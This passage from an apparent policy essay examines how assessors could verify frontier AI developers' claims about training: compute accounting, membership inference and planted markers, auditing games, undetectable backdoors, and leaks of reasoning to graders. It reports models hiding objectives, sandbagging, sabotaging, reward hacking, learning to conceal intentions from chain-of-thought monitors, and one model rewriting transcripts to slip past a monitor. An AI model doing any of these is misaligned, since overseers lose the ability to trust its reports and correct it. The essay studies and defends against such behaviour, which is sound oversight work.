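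Scher and Thiergart describe a related approach called *compute accounting*. A data centre operator records what its chips did, a verifier checks the records, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run.

Suppose a developer claims to have stayed under 10²⁵ operations and declares a run of 6 × 10²⁴. It owns 20,000 H100 chips, and the verifier looks at a period of 90 days. Shavit puts the top speed of an H100 at about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If training reaches 40% of that speed, one chip-hour is worth

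0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations.

| Use of the chips, according to the register | Chip-hours | Training operations that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Total available (20,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours) | 43.2 million | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Declared run | 4.2 million | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Answering customers' requests | 28.0 million | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Other experiments | 6.0 million | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Switched off or under repair | 3.0 million | None |
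| Unexplained | 2.0 million | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |

The unexplained hours could still hide a run that breaks the developer's limit. The developer has 4 × 10²⁴ operations to spare, more than the estimated 2.9 × 10²⁴ that could fit in those hours, but a hidden run that reached 56% of top speed would use up the whole margin. An H100 can also do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, which would make it easier to exceed the limit in the same time. To be safe, the verifier would want an explanation for most of those 2 million hours, even though they are less than 5% of the total.

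The larger entries matter more. If a tenth of the hours recorded as customer service had really gone into training the released model, they would have added 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations and taken the total just over the limit. Even if the records were honest, the total would exceed the limit, at 1.46 × 10²⁵, if the experiments were abandoned versions of the same model and the rule counted those. The monthly reports proposed in California's SB 27 would give a verifier figures for some of these entries, but somebody would still have to check those figures.

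Replay can confirm a declared training run. If the developer won't let its code leave its premises, both sides need a data centre they trust to do the replay, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult. It is harder to confirm that chips are serving customers rather than training a model. A verifier might measure the chips' power use, but a developer could disguise training by running it 20% slower. A more reliable option is to divide the chips into groups of perhaps 128 and restrict the connections between groups. Each group could still answer customers' text requests, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. The restriction would hinder services that handle images or video, and new methods of training over slow connections might defeat it.

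Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that inspectors could start counting chips within a year. They estimated that chips that report their own location would take two to four years, and that a secure monitoring processor that fits beside existing chips could be designed and tested in less than two. They judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them.

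Even a complete register covers only the chips the verifier knows about. The developer could have rented others through a subsidiary, or trained part of the model in a partner's data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for missing chips by tracking sales from the few companies that make them, which they consider more reliable than searching for secret buildings. They also recommend interviews and whistleblower protections, which need no new hardware and could reveal where a hidden run took place, since an engineer who worked on it would know.

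## What can the finished model reveal about its training?

Replay, cryptographic proofs and chip inspections all need the developer's cooperation. An assessor who has the model but no trustworthy records can still try to infer from the weights how it was trained. Training on a text or rewarding a behaviour leaves traces in the weights. Such traces can sometimes show that a developer used a text, but a missing trace is rarely good evidence that it didn't.

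### Testing for one text

*Membership inference* means testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Models tend to predict a text better after training on it, which is also the basis of Choi and colleagues' overfitting test for checkpoints. With only the finished model, the simplest test statistic is the average prediction error on the text:

T(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

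where the text x has n tokens, and p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If T is below a chosen cutoff, the tester concludes that the text was in the training data.

A model may predict some texts well without having trained on them, such as a standard legal notice, because it has seen hundreds like them. Better tests therefore compare T with the error of a *reference model* that did not train on the text.

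The *false-positive rate* is the chance that the test gives a positive result when the model did not train on the text. If the developer trained the model 1,000 times without one newspaper article, and the test gave a positive result for that article on ten of those models, its false-positive rate for the article would be 1%.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. They used models with public training data and up to 12 billion weights. Guessing would score 0.5, and nearly every score was below 0.6. For Wikipedia articles, the best test scored 0.58 against the largest model. Scores were clearly higher only for computer code.

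Large models learn from enormous datasets and usually process each text about once, so they memorise little of the data. "Unseen" texts are also rarely entirely new. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia articles appeared in the training data. Duan and colleagues also found that changing a few words of a training text could make the tests classify it as unseen, often with higher confidence than for texts that really were unseen. A developer that had trained on lightly edited newspaper articles might therefore go undetected.

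Using far more computation for the test helps only a little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models to run one of the strongest known tests. Its score never reached 0.7 against models that had read each text once. When they trained a small model with two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

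### Why a positive result may not be proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that even a much better membership inference test could not settle a dispute over whether a commercial model was trained on a particular text. The accuser has to show that the test's false-positive rate is low, which requires knowing how the model would have behaved without that text. Outsiders don't know what else was in the training data, and they could hardly afford to retrain the model.

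Researchers have tried several substitutes. One is to run the test on articles published after the model's training data ended, but these articles mention later events, which alone may make them harder for the model. Another is to compare a published article with its unpublished drafts, but the final version is probably better written, and publishing it also changes the rest of the web.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this last problem by supposing that J.K. Rowling chose the name Harry Potter at random and could equally well have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because it had trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia entries about him. The same problem arises for a newspaper that other websites quote.

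### One document or a whole collection

When a developer publishes everything, researchers can build the missing comparison. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the model's training with the chosen documents swapped in. The institute's own model had been trained on the same data in the same order except for the swaps, so it was close to an ideal reference.

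The main results cover 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with one document from each pair inserted once. In 85% of the pairs, the model's predictions improved more on the inserted document than on its partner. The difference averaged only about 2% in the probability of each token and varied a lot between documents. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test caught 3.8% of the inserted documents, and an improved version caught 8.8%. The share of scientific papers caught rose from 6% when they were inserted once to 14% when inserted twice, 41% when inserted four times and 79% when inserted eight times, although the figures for repeated papers rest on only about 100 pairs each.

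Pooling documents helps even more. Banaei and colleagues' average effect was 0.71 times its spread across pairs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the standard formula gives the number of pairs needed as

((1.64 + 0.84) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.2,

or 13 in practice. (The figures 1.64 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%.) Earlier work by Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, had likewise found that these tests work on language models only when the tester has several documents.

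An outsider would not have such a good reference model. Banaei and colleagues needed 14 pairs with one trained on the institute's original data in a different order, but 87 with a published checkpoint from before this stage of training.

The tester also needs similar documents that the model has definitely not seen. Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted became about 4% easier to predict per token, nearly twice the effect of inserting a paper, apparently because the model had read other papers like them. Without well-matched papers for comparison, a tester could easily mistake familiarity with a subject for training on a particular text.

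*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested, in more realistic conditions, three methods for detecting whether a model trained on a whole dataset. Across 25 models, the methods were right in 201 of 335 checks, or 60%. The best method compares the suspect data with similar unseen data. It was right in 28 of 32 checks where the two sets matched closely, but it raised false alarms where they differed. Another method, which generates its own comparison text, was right in 12 of the same 32 checks. The third flagged every dataset in those checks, whether or not the model had trained on it. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests cannot yet replace open records of where data came from.

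### Markers planted in advance

A publisher that plans ahead can avoid the problem of the missing comparison. Suppose a newspaper draws a random nine-digit number and hides it in the code of a web page, where a program copying the page will pick it up but readers won't see it. After a developer releases a model, the newspaper ranks all N possible numbers by how well the model predicts each one. If the model's training was unaffected by the draw, the real number is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, so

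chance of a false accusation ≤ k / N

when the newspaper accuses the developer only if the number is among the top k. With a billion possible numbers, a place in the top 10 million gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%. Zhang and colleagues regard this as sound evidence because the probability comes from the newspaper's own random draw, so nobody has to guess how another training run would have turned out.

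Developers may strip hidden text when they clean web pages. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) therefore put the marker in the wording. A language model rewrites each document several times, each time with a different secret key that makes certain words slightly more likely. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. If a model later predicts the published versions consistently better than the private ones, it was probably trained on the published versions.

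Rastogi and colleagues marked four sets of test questions and mixed them into 6.7 billion tokens of training text for a model with a billion weights. Each question appeared once, and each set made up less than 0.001% of the data. Their method detected all four sets. If the model had not trained on the questions, the probability of results this strong would have ranged from about seven in 10,000 to seven in a million. They found no false positives in models that had not trained on the marked questions.

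These tests need the model's token probabilities, which commercial services often hide. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a marker that shows up instead in a model's ordinary answers. However, its tests covered fine-tuning, and in one experiment about half of the data was marked. Any newspaper's articles would make up a much smaller share of a pretraining set.

A marker has to be planted before training, so it can't help a newspaper with articles that developers have already copied. Editors may also object to having a language model rewrite every article before publication. For older articles, the best evidence is *extraction*, getting the model to reproduce a long and distinctive passage from a short prompt. Zhang and colleagues accept this evidence as sound because a model is very unlikely to produce such a passage by chance.

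### Searching for a hidden objective

Assessors may also want to know what the training rewarded. Researchers use *auditing games* to test how well auditors can discover this. In these games, one team trains a model with a secret flaw and another team looks for it.

Marks and colleagues ran a game in 2025 with a model that had learned to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues seem to cite the same game when they report that the team that could only query the model failed. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck.

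Automated auditors have since played the same game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model. Two tools were key to winning, one for examining the model's internal activity and one for searching its training data. An assessor without trustworthy training data would lose the second. The agents in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) use data access in another way, reading the fine-tuning dataset first to choose questions likely to expose a harmful change.

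Auditors did much worse in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained two models to hide some of their abilities and gave three honest models odd habits as decoys. The auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models and study their internal activity. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one model that was hiding its abilities and accusing all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

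Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI auditor could make ten guesses about each model, and an attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 36% of attempts with an ordinary chat interface and 58% with the best additional tool. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51% of attempts on the easiest group and 22% on the hardest, whose models had learned the behaviour from examples and then received stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

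Another approach is to make the model describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known quirks, then trained a small add-on that made each copy report its own quirk. With the add-on attached to Sheshadri and colleagues' models, the auditor succeeded in 59% of attempts. On a replica of Marks and colleagues' model, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 planted or related habits but never the objective behind them. An assessor could therefore find many of a model's habits this way without learning what its training had rewarded.

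Auditors do better when a model isn't hiding anything. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work openly. A human auditor working with an automated auditor correctly classified all three, along with two harmless models, within two hours. The automated auditor alone flagged only one saboteur, because its summaries lost the clearest evidence among thousands of transcripts.

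Even a reliable measure of bad behaviour may not reveal its cause. *Gram* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated tasks designed to tempt them into sabotage. In many of these cases, the models seemed overeager to finish the task or play a role. An assessor can't tell from the rate alone which data or rewards made them overeager.

### Backdoors that no test can find

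Better tools may not solve the problem if the developer is dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious trainer can give a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, a backdoor that no practical test of the model's answers can detect. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve with any realistic amount of computing power.

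For some training methods, even an assessor with the full weights and all the training data could be unable to detect the backdoor. The trainer could plant it while using the agreed data and algorithm, by secretly controlling the random numbers used in training. This is a good reason for a replay protocol to fix how the trainer gets its random seed.

These results show what a determined cheat could do in principle, not that every backdoor is undetectable. The stronger result covers only a narrow class of training methods, and neither result concerns accidental flaws. Auditors can also find some deliberate flaws. Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models that secretly answered harmful requests written in code, and their method detected the missing refusals at least once in seven of them. But an assessor who finds no backdoor in a model cannot certify that it has none.

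### Why finding nothing proves little

Membership tests have the same weakness. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer used a certain article and runs a test as good as the basic one in Banaei and colleagues' experiment, which catches 3.8% of used documents with a 1% false-positive rate. A positive result would raise the probability to

0.038 / (0.038 + 0.01) ≈ 79%,

while a negative result would lower it only to

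0.962 / (0.962 + 0.99) ≈ 49%.

Tests that pool evidence across many texts are called *dataset inference*. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), which describes one of the methods that Zarzecki and colleagues tested, treats a negative result as inconclusive. Traces of training documents also fade as training continues. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted in the first sixth of their training run had lost at least 79% of their measured peak effect by the end. Post-training then removed only about a tenth of the remaining average effect, so fine-tuning a model into a chatbot does not necessarily erase the evidence.

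A negative result is more informative if the test would almost certainly have detected use of the data. Suppose a newspaper had marked thousands of articles, and its test had a 99% chance of detecting a model trained on all of them, with a 1% false-positive rate. If the newspaper had thought it 50% likely that the developer trained on all the marked articles, a negative result would reduce that to about 1%. For Claim 1, this would be good evidence against wholesale copying. It would not rule out training on a few articles, paraphrases, or copies with the markers removed, so the literal claim that the developer used no data from the archive would remain unproved.

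A positive result could be enough to refute Claim 1. If the model reproduced several paragraphs of an article, the developer would have to show that the text came from another source, such as a website that quoted the newspaper.

For Claim 2, the assessor could ask the model about hazardous biology. If it recited a long passage from a paper that the filter should have removed, either the filter missed the text or the developer added it later. A good general answer is weaker evidence, because the model may have inferred it from ordinary textbooks. A poor answer could mean that the developer filtered the data, or that it trained the model on unfiltered data and then taught it to refuse such questions or answer them weakly. In Taylor and colleagues' game, training a model on a single correct answer restored the hidden abilities of both models that had them, so similar training might reveal hidden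 knowledge here. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement would not prove that the model had been hiding the knowledge. Comparing the model's prediction error on hazardous and ordinary papers would also be inconclusive, because training on a lot of legitimate virology can make unseen hazardous papers easier to predict.

Planted texts could help show whether hazardous material was filtered out, if the developer cooperates before training. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding some test questions to the training data at known rates, to measure how much memorisation inflates a model's scores. An assessor could adapt this by writing harmless documents that look hazardous to the filter, each with a random marker. The developer would put half of them through the filter and add the other half after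 filtering. If the finished model had learned only the second half's markers, the assessor would have evidence that the filter removed the first half, because the model was able to learn such markers. The developer would have to be unable to recognise the planted documents, or it could remove them by hand and leave the real hazardous texts in place.

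## Can alignment choices be turned into requirements an assessor can check?

An assessor can test a data filter with a planted marker because the developer and the assessor agree on what the filter should remove. Alignment training rarely has such a clear target. Staff decide how a model should behave and what to reward, and an assessor might confirm each decision without knowing whether any were wise.

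### What alignment staff decide

Alignment training often begins with a published statement of how the model should behave. Human raters then follow written instructions to compare the model's answers. They are too slow to grade everything, so the developer trains a *reward model* to predict their judgements and uses it to score many more answers. For longer tasks, engineers build *environments*, such as a simulated office computer with a program that scores the result. Staff look for flaws, choose which ones to correct, and decide when the model is ready.

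For each decision, an assessor can ask whether the developer followed its stated procedure, whether that procedure was good, and whether it worked.

| Decision | Did the developer follow its procedure? | Was it a good procedure? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intended behaviour | Did staff use the published version? | Does it settle the conflicts the model will meet? | Does the model act on it? |
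| Raters and instructions | Did trained raters have the current instructions? | Do the instructions favour honest answers over pleasing ones? | Do the ratings match careful expert judgement? |
| Reward model | Did staff test it on ratings it had not seen? | Was that test hard enough? | Are high-scoring answers really better? |
| Environments | Did each one pass a review before use? | Does the review find tasks that a model can cheat on? | Did the model learn the task or the cheat? |
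| Flaws to correct | Did staff log each flaw and what they did about it? | Do they fix causes, or only the examples they noticed? | Has the flaw gone in new situations too? |
| When to stop | Did the model meet the planned criteria? | Were the criteria strict enough? | Does the released model still meet them? |

Conformity assessment is suited to checking whether a developer followed its procedure, because the assessor only has to compare records with written rules. To judge the procedure itself, assessors need a standard that experts have agreed on, or each will apply a personal opinion. To find out whether the procedure worked, they need to measure the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an AI agent that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand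 end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. It would still have got full marks on a test with the coin in its usual place.

Even checking whether staff followed the rules can be a big job. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026 in the safeguards on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models. An assessor could read the contractors' instructions and a sample of their ratings, but Anthropic itself took eleven months to notice that a safeguard wasn't running on these conversations.

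Anthropic's April 2026 update on the risks of its Claude Mythos Preview model bears on all three questions. The company reviewed environments before training and ran a monitor during training to look for misbehaviour. An assessor could confirm both from logs. To test the monitor, Anthropic gave it realistic examples of reward hacking, and it caught about 90% of them often enough to raise a severe alert. In one case it missed, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it. Anthropic then gave Mythos Preview the monitor's reasoning and had it repeatedly rewrite transcripts that the monitor had reliably caught. About 40% of the hacks dropped below the threshold for a severe alert. The company considers that test unrealistically hard, because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. No standard specifies whether a 90% catch rate is good enough.

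Anthropic concluded that it had reduced but not eliminated the direct effects of reward hacking. It also admitted that it had not known how much risk the model posed when it first gave staff access. The monitor had detected loosely similar cheating during training, but nobody could tell how that would carry over to real work. Anthropic then added environments that penalised the model for exceeding its permissions or taking on more than the task required.

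Deciding which flaws to correct is especially hard to reduce to a rule. Anthropic chose not to correct some behaviour connected with whistleblowing because it had not done enough work to understand the cause. An assessor whose checklist required correcting all known flaws would have to record a failure. Yet the company's reason is sensible, since training away the visible examples can leave the cause in place and make it harder to detect. To guard against this, Anthropic keeps the audits and monitors that find a problem separate from the simple test that staff use while working on a fix, and keeps both separate from the training data. An assessor could check that separation by comparing lists of files.

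### Did a grader see the reasoning?

Claim 4, that the developer never rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, looks like the easiest alignment claim to check because it is about what went into a piece of software.

Monitoring a model's reasoning is useful because the model often writes down what it is about to do. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o, a weaker model, read o3-mini's reasoning during coding tasks. This could catch cheating far more effectively than watching only the model's actions and output. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. A little of this training improved behaviour, but with enough of it the model learned to hide its intentions. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz draws from this the general rule that developers should train on the final result and never on whatever they use to detect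 misbehaviour.

To assess Claim 4, somebody has to define what counts as a reward. In April, Anthropic said it did not train against written reasoning, with two exceptions. Some fine-tuning examples, based on earlier models' transcripts, had passed through filters with access to the reasoning. A technical error also gave the code that calculated rewards access to the reasoning in some environments. The error clearly breaches the claim, but the filters do so only if the definition includes choosing examples by their reasoning, which has a similar effect to rewarding it.

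With a definition in hand, an assessor would ask for:

1. a list of every environment and grader in the run, with the version of the code;
2. the code that assembles the text each grader receives;
3. a random sample of those texts, as the software logged them during training;
4. the filters that selected fine-tuning examples;
5. the rules staff used to choose between checkpoints.

Reading code is slow, and the leak may be in a part nobody thought to read. Redwood Research suggests a more direct test. The assessor takes a random episode (one attempt at a task), changes only the reasoning, and runs the grader again. If the score changes by more than it does when the grader scores the same text twice, the grader is probably reading the reasoning.

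A leak can go unnoticed for months because the grader still returns a score and the model still improves. Redwood guesses that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel, that any of them could have made the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It estimates that noticing the problem in an earlier model should have taken a few hours of work, and that a fairly reliable check on new environments would have taken a couple of weeks to set up.

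Anthropic disclosed in April that the error had affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, all in three areas: operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A different error had already exposed under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of its training.

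By August the company had found more. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes its new estimates, which are lower bounds. Redwood had suggested that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have exposed the 8% error. The last column gives the chance that a sample of 100 would include a leak at each of the new rates, calculated as for the contaminated bottles.

| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning, August estimate | Chance that 100 random samples include one |
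|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

The estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, perhaps because the August figures count only episodes that Anthropic went on to train on. The company now believes the exposure substantially damaged its ability to monitor that model through its reasoning. It also said it had previously believed almost all the leaks were gone, and then found more. If it had signed Claim 4 at a time when it believed this, it would have made a false declaration in good faith.

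The requirement has to exist before training starts, as an older case shows. Graders also saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning, but according to Redwood, Anthropic seems to have been unclear at the time about whether it wanted to avoid this. An auditor checking the company against its own rules might therefore have found nothing to report.

OpenAI had a similar accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that the company built a system to detect such leaks automatically, ran it on past training, and found that graders had been reading the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of episodes in part of the training. OpenAI checked for harm and found that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores, and that a measure of how well monitors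 could use the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant. That measure also did not change when OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and said the evidence had removed about 80% of the extra concern about releasing the models that the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was about effects too rare for OpenAI's tests to detect. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only in those, the penalty would apply to about 15 in every million episodes, and the model might just learn to stop mentioning the wish. The reviewer put the chance of this general kind of suppression at perhaps 3%.

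Claim 4 uses the word "never", so any of the affected models would fail it, including the one with a leak of 0.2%. A numerical limit would be more practical. A summary on the trading platform Webull reports that Anthropic's new controls aim to keep leaks below 0.1% of episodes. An assessor would need to check about 3,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of finding a leak of that size. But nobody knows whether 0.1% is safe. OpenAI has run experiments on how much grading of this kind it takes to change a model's reasoning, and all but one used more affected samples than any of its released models had. The researchers found no substantial change in the properties they examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. The reviewer pointed out that other properties, such as whether a model admits to bad intentions, might change after much less grading. More experiments like these could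 eventually establish a tested link between a setting and a result, like the one a welding engineer has.

Even if Claim 4 were true, some doubt about the reasoning would remain. Models sometimes think in the answer itself, where graders can see it, and habits learned there can spread to the private reasoning. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that this indirect pressure has affected Anthropic's models more than the accidents did.

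### Did the model learn the document?

Claim 5 is that the developer trained the model to follow a published statement of values. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published one, and the two documents are quite different.

OpenAI's Model Spec had about 28,000 words in mid-2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025). It has rules for conflicting instructions, risky situations and sensitive topics, and defaults for matters such as honesty and style. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is less like a rule book. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution*, an essay by an OpenAI researcher, compares it to a letter from the company to its model, and quotes Anthropic's wish for Claude "to be a good person". An assessor could test whether a model obeys the right party when two instructions conflict, but two assessors asked whether a model is a good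 person would probably choose different tests.

Neither company wrote its document for assessors. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" that OpenAI's systems are still moving towards, and says the Spec keeps changing. An attestation would therefore have to name the version and include a rule for models whose training spanned more than one version.

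The training itself is easier to pin down. The Future of Life Institute lists three uses of the Model Spec: human raters follow it when they compare answers, OpenAI teaches its reasoning models to read and think about it before they answer, and a set of test prompts measures how well they comply. Each of these leaves something to inspect, such as the raters' manual, the fine-tuning examples or the test results. An assessor could break Claim 5 into statements such as these:

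1. Raters and automated graders worked from version X of the document.
2. For each section of the document, the developer can point to the training data or graders meant to teach it.
3. Staff looked for rewards that conflicted with the document, and recorded what they did about them.
4. On a named test, the model broke the document's rules in fewer than a stated share of cases.

The third statement is needed because a model may be trained with one grader that rewards honesty and a hundred environments that give a confident bluff a higher reward. Anthropic has made a commitment that would help, quoted by Mowshowitz, to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for, among other things, training processes or data that conflict with the constitution. In August, the company reported only some progress on its planned safeguards. If it completes this one, an outside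 assessor could ask for the list of conflicts found and choose some to investigate.

Researchers have begun to measure the fourth. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) used an AI agent to put models through adversarial scenarios, also searched for simpler failures in single answers, and checked each suspect transcript against the company's document. It tested seven models on each document. Claude Sonnet 4 broke Anthropic's constitution in 15.0% of cases, and the later Sonnet 4.6 did so in 2.0%. On the Model Spec, the rate fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2, and the severity of the worst violation fell from 10 to 7 out of 10.

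These figures can't rank the two companies, because each family of models took a different test, and the test with the vaguer rules may be easier to pass. They also don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the scenarios were designed to provoke failures. A pass mark would have to account for severity as well as frequency, since a 2% violation rate might be excellent if the violations are rude remarks but unacceptable if they are deleted databases.

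The result of a check also depends on which model judges the answers. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2026) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own documents, and used each developer's model to judge the answers. It found gaps of up to 20% between what the documents called for and what the judges saw in the answers. A judge from the same developer may share the tested model's misreading of a rule, and so pass answers that the people who wrote the rule would fail.

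A good score is weak evidence of how a model was trained. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* could not determine from outside what caused the improvements. The essay on Claude's constitution says that the two companies' leading models behave much alike, even though their documents differ. So a model might score well on a document that played little part in its training. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* separates evidence of how models behave from evidence of what developers do, and finds significant gaps in both. Claim 5 needs both kinds of evidence, because it asserts that the developer trained the model in a certain way and implies that the training succeeded.

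Claims 4 and 5 can also conflict. A developer that teaches a model to think about its rules by fine-tuning it on well-reasoned examples is shaping the model's written reasoning. That may be a good way to make the model follow the document, but under a strict definition of Claim 4, the developer could no longer make that claim.

### Judging an argument instead of a list

The main alternative to checking requirements one by one is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced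 safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

Suppose a developer wants to let its staff use a new model. Its argument might run as follows:

1. To do serious damage, the model would have to plan in its written reasoning.
2. The reasoning would reveal such a plan, because training never gave the model a reason to hide one.
3. A monitor reads the reasoning and can stop the model in time.

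Claim 4 supports the second step. Suppose a leak turns up in 2.7% of episodes. An assessor with a fixed list has to record a failure if the list allows no leaks and a pass if it allows them in under 3% of episodes. A reviewer of the safety case would ask how much the leak weakens the second step and whether other evidence could make up for it. The reviewer might also reject the argument for a model with no leak, for instance because the first step could be false. Anthropic acknowledges that a model may not need much written reasoning to do a task subtly badly on purpose.

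Anthropic's risk reports work in this way. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from the company's models was very low but not negligible, and published one internal review of the argument and one by METR. The April 2026 update ranks three reasons for some confidence in Mythos Preview's training: the worst kinds of misalignment would probably have left signs that the monitor could detect, the environments did not reward seeking power, and similar training had not previously produced models with coherent bad aims. Anthropic gave the last reason less weight than in earlier reports. A checklist does not allow for that sort of adjustment, and it could not have led to METR's finding that one of the company's reports failed to support its conclusion.

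This flexibility makes the verdict depend heavily on how far the reviewer trusts the author. Redwood's reviewer considered OpenAI's evidence about its leak under three assumptions. If the missing details were probably harmless, OpenAI's conclusion looked very reasonable. If the reviewer ignored every statement that came without evidence, it looked somewhat weaker. If OpenAI had picked its evidence to persuade, the case was "absolutely not convincing". One of the missing details was the scale of the reinforcement learning, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. A company whose products depend on a favourable verdict has a motive to select its evidence, so an assessor would often have to make the third assumption and would need enough access to check what the company left out.

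OpenAI's guidelines give the first review to its own managers, which in ISO's terms is first-party assessment. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that each of several senior people, such as a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should be able to veto a training run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, and a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. Staff should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing or grading training data. Separately, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI has brought in outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

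An ordinary auditor could check most of those guidelines. The auditor could look for the signatures, trigger a test alert to see whether the run stops, or ask for everything a particular model graded. The two methods can therefore work together, with an auditor confirming that the review took place as planned and specialists judging whether the argument holds. The specialists' verdict would still be an expert opinion, and another team might reach a different one.

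### Is it too early for a standard?

There is a good case that nobody can write an alignment standard yet. Anthropic described alignment training as "unsettled science" in September 2026. OpenAI expects its guidelines to change, and doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because models show new and complex behaviour at each level of ability. GovAI lists as open questions how to evaluate a model's adherence to its published document and whether to regulate it. A standard that told developers how to choose raters or weigh honesty against helpfulness would mostly reflect its authors' opinions.

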